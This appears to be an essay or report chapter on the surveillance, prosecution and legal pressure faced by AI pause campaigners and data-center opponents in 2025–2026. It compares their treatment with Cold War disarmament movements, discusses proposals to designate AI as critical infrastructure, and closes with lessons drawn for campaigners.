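Pause campaigns have not yet stopped any training runs. Residents opposed to nearby data centers have blocked or delayed projects worth more than $150 billion, and they won 40 of the 41 ballot measures in November. An official who cares about practical effects would watch these residents before pause campaigners. The records from 2026 are consistent with this, since nearly all of them concern data centers.

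Pause campaigners ask for far more than a local refusal, so they would threaten the programme more if they came close to winning. They have recently gained a great deal of support. Schneier, a writer on security, calls the backlash against AI one of the rare emotional issues that cross party lines. The four senators-elect he says channelled it are all Democrats, but there are many signs of opposition on the right, including Steve Bannon's signature on the superintelligence statement.

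Support in both parties makes it harder, but not impossible, for a government to dismiss a campaign as partisan troublemaking. Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, sponsored the Freeze resolution in the Senate, yet Reagan still talked about foreign agents. Popularity also gives officials a motive to collect information, as it did with CND before the 1983 election. After public questioning of Women Strike for Peace drew too much ridicule, a closed hearing and CIA infiltration followed. Broad support may therefore protect pause groups from open accusations more than from secret methods.

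### Arrests, subpoenas and company monitoring

Stop AI has had the most trouble with the law. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, its members chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco offices on 22 February 2025 and sat down in front of it. Police told the protesters that they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. When they refused, officers cited them and cut the chain.

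In June 2026 a jury convicted one of the protesters, Wynd Kaufmyn, then 68, of interfering with a business, trespassing, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the jury had rejected the idea that "protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". In August Kaufmyn went to jail to serve a 14-day sentence, which time served reduced to about a week. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) describes her sentence as the first for anti-AI activity. In IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026), she urges the heads of AI companies to regain their humanity.

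The women who danced on the silo at Greenham Common also received fourteen days from magistrates. Local prosecutors charged Kaufmyn with ordinary local offences, and nobody accused her of sabotage or of helping China. Her case therefore supports the view that police and courts respond to lawbreaking, but it provides little evidence about security agencies. The same is true of the case of the 13 students whom police removed from OpenAI's Washington office on 10 August after a two-hour occupation (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

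Lawful protest has continued. In July, hundreds of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter 2026, *Photos*). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* describes peaceful protesters outside the courthouse every day during the trial of Elon Musk's case against OpenAI.

That lawsuit had already drawn in groups that wanted limits on AI. By October 2025, OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One was the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest funder, according to Field's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (2025). Another was Encode, which had worked on SB 53, a California law that protects whistleblowers at large AI companies. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, wrote that a sheriff's deputy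 came to his door at dinner time and that OpenAI wanted all his private communications about the bill. Zvi's *OpenAI #15* reprints his account.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI executive Jason Kwon explained the company's actions by saying that Encode had sided with Musk in the lawsuit, that OpenAI wanted to know about conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, and that sending a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure. Asking about such ties was reasonable in the case of the Future of Life Institute, because Musk gave it $10 million in 2015 and signed its letter. It was much less reasonable in the case of Encode, since Calvin says Musk is not involved there.

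The demands also went beyond money. Tyler Johnston, the only employee of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told an interviewer that OpenAI wanted to know about "every former employee we had spoken to and what we said to them". He said it also asked about every congressional office, according to Futurism. OpenAI could have answered the question about Musk with a list of donors. Naming former employees would expose people who had taken a risk by talking, much as complying with Senator Dodd's request for Pauling's letters would have done.

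This is the clearest case of pressure on company staff in the published reports, and it came from a company rather than a government. According to Field, current and former OpenAI employees criticised the tactic, which suggests it did not frighten everyone. The lawsuit settled nothing about the nonprofits, because the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late (Fortune, 2026), and that verdict did not depend on who had paid OpenAI's critics.

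AI companies and their contractors also watch protesters. Boguslaw (2026) obtained material from firms that sell intelligence on hostility to AI, including RANE and Liferaft. In March 2025, RANE offered the federal energy regulator an assessment of "anti-technology sector sentiment". Liferaft scanned thousands of posts for anger at AI executives and warned its clients about a shift towards "coordinated rhetoric", which most successful lawful campaigns go through. Boguslaw argues that the July march in San Francisco would meet these firms' criteria, but he does not show that any of them reported on it.

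In a later article Boguslaw describes how Anthropic's security staff learned from a monitoring service that protesters had brought a demonstration forward, which left about an hour to take an executive out by another route. The company also keeps track of people whose behaviour worries it, and it reported a man to police after he told its chatbot that he had bought a rifle and had the chief executive "in his sights". The man said he was joking. Few people would want a company to ignore such a message. Anthropic's advertisement for a new analyst is more open to objection, because it listed "activism" between crime and attacks by foreign states among the threats the analyst would investigate. Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment.

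Private monitoring of critics is not new. Georgia Power kept files on critics of its reactors in the 1970s. Such monitoring is hard to study because researchers can't request a company's files under the Freedom of Information Act unless the company has passed them to an agency. Companies may also give agencies too much information. In Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*, a legal expert says that AI companies face growing pressure to "over-disclose" as the public turns against them.

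### Violence and the question of names

The most serious violence linked to fear of AI itself, as opposed to data centers, is the alleged firebombing of Altman's home on 10 April 2026. PauseAI and Stop AI both disowned the accused. In June police were trying to identify a young woman who they thought might have helped him, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). By July the court had scheduled his preliminary hearing, according to *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026). Neither article describes an inquiry into PauseAI or Stop AI.

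No published record from a US security agency appears to name PauseAI, Pause AI US or Stop AI as a target of surveillance. According to Sledge and Biddle, the Philadelphia bulletin is about data centers. Boguslaw writes that Secretary of State Marco Rubio told his staff the department was monitoring an alliance of "militant anti-tech and eco-terrorist movements", a phrase that could include or exclude almost anyone. Court papers name Stop AI because its members broke the law, and OpenAI's subpoenas name the Future of Life Institute because of a lawsuit. Investigators in the Altman case have very probably looked at PauseAI's online forum, where the accused had posted, but that would be normal police work.

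This absence is weak evidence that agencies have ignored the pause groups. Journalists have published only part of the material they obtained, and agencies usually name groups in case files, which they keep secret for much longer than bulletins. In 1983 a CND member could have pointed to a similar absence while MI5 was tapping John Cox's telephone.

### Should AI be critical infrastructure?

On 6 August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, asked the president to designate AI as critical infrastructure. A 2001 law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The government recognises 16 such sectors. The group's paper *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), by Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, proposes adding AI, including models, chips, data centers and the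 platforms that deliver AI to customers.

Their case follows the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA) test for a sector. Its parts should share a function, its disruption should be debilitating, existing rules should be inadequate, and federal coordination should help. In 2024, the White House declined to make space systems and biotechnology separate sectors. Kelly and Maksimov argue that AI differs because no regulator's remit matches its risks and because some of those risks are new, such as the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. They also point out that Iran struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) had warned two months earlier that no federal agency was responsible for leading the response to such an attack.

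Designating AI as critical infrastructure would give the sector a lead agency, mandatory reporting of cyber incidents and common security standards. Intelligence agencies would also assess risks to AI and share their assessments with companies where the law allows. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* reports that companies in such sectors get cybersecurity software, help after attacks and real-time threat intelligence, often for free.

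The objection to the designation is that companies and agencies would exchange information about critics as well as hackers. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, cites unnamed sources who told him that the designation would serve largely to increase surveillance of individual critics. Kelly and Maksimov do not discuss protesters and are mostly concerned with attacks by foreign states and criminals. They also want enforceable standards for AI companies, which makes it less likely that their real purpose is to protect those companies from criticism.

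However, the objection does not depend on a hidden motive. Kelly and Maksimov note that a single person with a weapon can damage a substation, and an analyst asked to assess that risk will look for people who are angry about data centers. Pennsylvania's homeland security office did the same with opponents of fracking in 2010. The Philadelphia analysts also wrote about a threat to "infrastructure" without any designation. The change would therefore not create this kind of surveillance, but it would give companies a regular channel for reporting people to agencies and more influence over who counts as a threat.

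Penalties could also become harsher. In 2017 Oklahoma raised the penalties for trespassing at pipelines and other sites listed as critical infrastructure, and other states later did the same. A federal designation would not change those laws, but legislators could cite it when deciding whether to add data centers. Under such a law, Kaufmyn might have faced far more than 14 days.

Congress could attach limits to a designation. It could forbid agencies to collect or share information about lawful protest under the programme, and it could publish the number of people whom companies report. It could also require a specific fact pointing to violence before anyone names a person, as Attorney General Levi did in 1976. None of these limits would stop companies from defending themselves against hackers.

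Matt Hayden and Bob Kolasky, former officials interviewed by CyberScoop, expect at least the leading AI developers to get critical infrastructure status eventually. Hayden also predicts a fight over which department would be in charge. A new programme, ANCHOR-CI, lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors, so AI developers could get the status without a presidential decision or much public debate.

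### A campaign that takes foreign money unknowingly

Suppose an American pause group accepts a grant from a small foundation, and a newspaper later shows that the money came from a Chinese ministry. Nobody in the group knew, and its demands did not change.

The most likely response is a public accusation that spreads to the whole movement. Reagan treated evidence about the US Peace Council as evidence about the Freeze, and members of Congress have already asked for investigations into opponents of data centers, citing one donor with links to China. Letters or subpoenas from a congressional committee and an FBI inquiry into the foundation would come next. We can be very confident about the accusation and fairly confident about the inquiries, because both have happened recently to other groups.

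A conviction is much less likely. Prosecutors in a foreign-agent case have to prove a relationship with a foreign principal and, for a crime, knowledge. The Peace Information Center was acquitted even though it had distributed a foreign committee's petition. The risk of conviction would rise quickly if the group kept the money after learning where it came from. The hardest thing to predict is whether the group would survive long enough to be cleared, since the Center dissolved before its acquittal.

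A domestic rival could fund a group in the same way. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary has defended the company's demands as an effort to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. If a competitor turned out to have funded one nonprofit's campaign, OpenAI would have a better case for questioning the rest, which would hurt the groups with no such donor.

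### A violent act by a former member

Suppose that a man leaves a pause group because he finds it too timid, and six months later he attacks an AI researcher.

He would face severe charges, and police would question people he had known in the group and read its messages. Both steps would be proper, because investigators would be following a specific fact about violence. It is uncertain what they would do after finding that he acted alone. Levi's rules would have required them to stop there unless they had further facts, but the present rules would let agents continue with an assessment of the group. Reporting on Women Strike for Peace continued after an officer had called such groups "very quiet," which suggests that some agents would do so.

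The Altman case is modestly reassuring. Eight months after the attack, no published report describes a prosecution of either pause group, and tens of thousands of people have since signed up to PauseAI's British campaign. But the accused was never a member, and the groups condemned the attack immediately. They would find it harder to distance themselves from an attack by a former organiser.

British law would treat property damage more harshly. In June 2026 Justice Jeremy Johnson sentenced four Palestine Action activists to several years in prison for a raid on an Elbit factory that caused £1.2 million of damage and left a police officer with a broken back. He found a "terrorist connection" because they had aimed to stop the company operating or to force the government to halt its production (Melley, 2026, *London judge sentences Palestine Action activists for raid at Israeli defense factory*).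 Prosecutors could use the same argument against a former pause campaigner who smashed servers. A minister could not ban a whole group for a former member's actions but could consider a ban if the group praised the attack, so condemning it promptly has legal as well as moral value.

### A government-run project with classified staff

The US government could move the most advanced AI work into a secret national project whose researchers would need security clearances. The Genesis Mission is very different because it spreads AI tools across ordinary science, but a president who believed the rhetoric about an AI race might want to go further.

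Employees would be in the most danger. An AI researcher at a private company who signs an open letter risks a job and perhaps some shares. A researcher at a secret project would also risk a clearance, and with it any other job in the field that requires one. The Supreme Court decided in 1988 that an administrative board could not review the reasons for denying a clearance, and courts have mostly stayed out of such decisions since. Oppenheimer lost his access partly because of advice he had been asked to give. Officials would very likely use this power against at least some critics, because it is easy to use, secret and lawful in most cases.

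Campaigners outside a secret government AI project would probably face more surveillance too, because counterintelligence officers protecting its secrets would have a reason to watch anyone who talked to its staff. Blockading its gates could bring federal charges rather than the week in jail that Kaufmyn served. The nuclear record is a closer guide to this case than to campaigns against private companies, but confidence should be moderate because secrecy would also make a leak more newsworthy. PauseAI's proposed treaty relies partly on whistleblowers, and the people best placed to blow the whistle would face the greatest penalties.

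### Lessons for campaigners

Advocates draw several practical lessons from this history, some better supported than others. Keeping open records is the best supported, at least against allegations of foreign control. Such records do not prevent allegations, but they help settle them sooner. Forsberg's dated drafts answered one such allegation, whereas the Danish artists may not have known who was paying for their advertisements.

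A group can publish its donors and budget without keeping a list of the company employees who talk to it. Women Strike for Peace kept no membership records, so the House committee had no membership list to demand, and Pauling protected his volunteers by refusing to hand over their names. Johnston's subpoena is a modern reason for the same caution.

The case for strict non-violence is also strong. It limited the penalties, denied officials their best argument, and kept ordinary supporters willing to take part. In Britain, it also keeps a group away from the law under which thousands of Palestine Action's supporters have faced arrest. But advocates sometimes overstate its benefits. Agencies still kept files on CND, and the Wethersfield defendants went to prison even though they were non-violent.

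Breaking the law without violence is a separate choice. Kaufmyn spent about a week in jail over a chained door and got more publicity than most lawful protests do, so Stop AI may think the tactic worthwhile. The Committee of 100 thought so too, until it moved from sit-downs in Trafalgar Square to an airbase. By refusing to break the law, PauseAI loses some attention but gains members who could not risk an arrest.

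The advice against loyalty purges rests on the weakest evidence. SANE excluded communists, split, and suffered another Senate attack anyway, while Women Strike for Peace refused to exclude anyone and made its accusers look foolish. But the two groups faced different committees in different years, and the women's humour and hats may have mattered more than their open membership. Excluding communists may also have helped SANE. Kennedy used its co-chairman, Norman Cousins, as an envoy to Khrushchev, and might have hesitated to do so if SANE had still looked open to communists.

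The record better supports a narrower rule, that groups should judge members by what they do. Holly Elmore expelled two men from her organisation because they wanted to break the law, and nobody had to testify about their beliefs or friends. SANE's charter required members to prove that their minds were free, which nobody could do to a hostile senator's satisfaction. If a senator or a president now demands that pause groups remove everyone with Chinese contacts, a group could answer that it bans violence, undisclosed foreign money and acting on a foreign government's instructions, all of which it can check.
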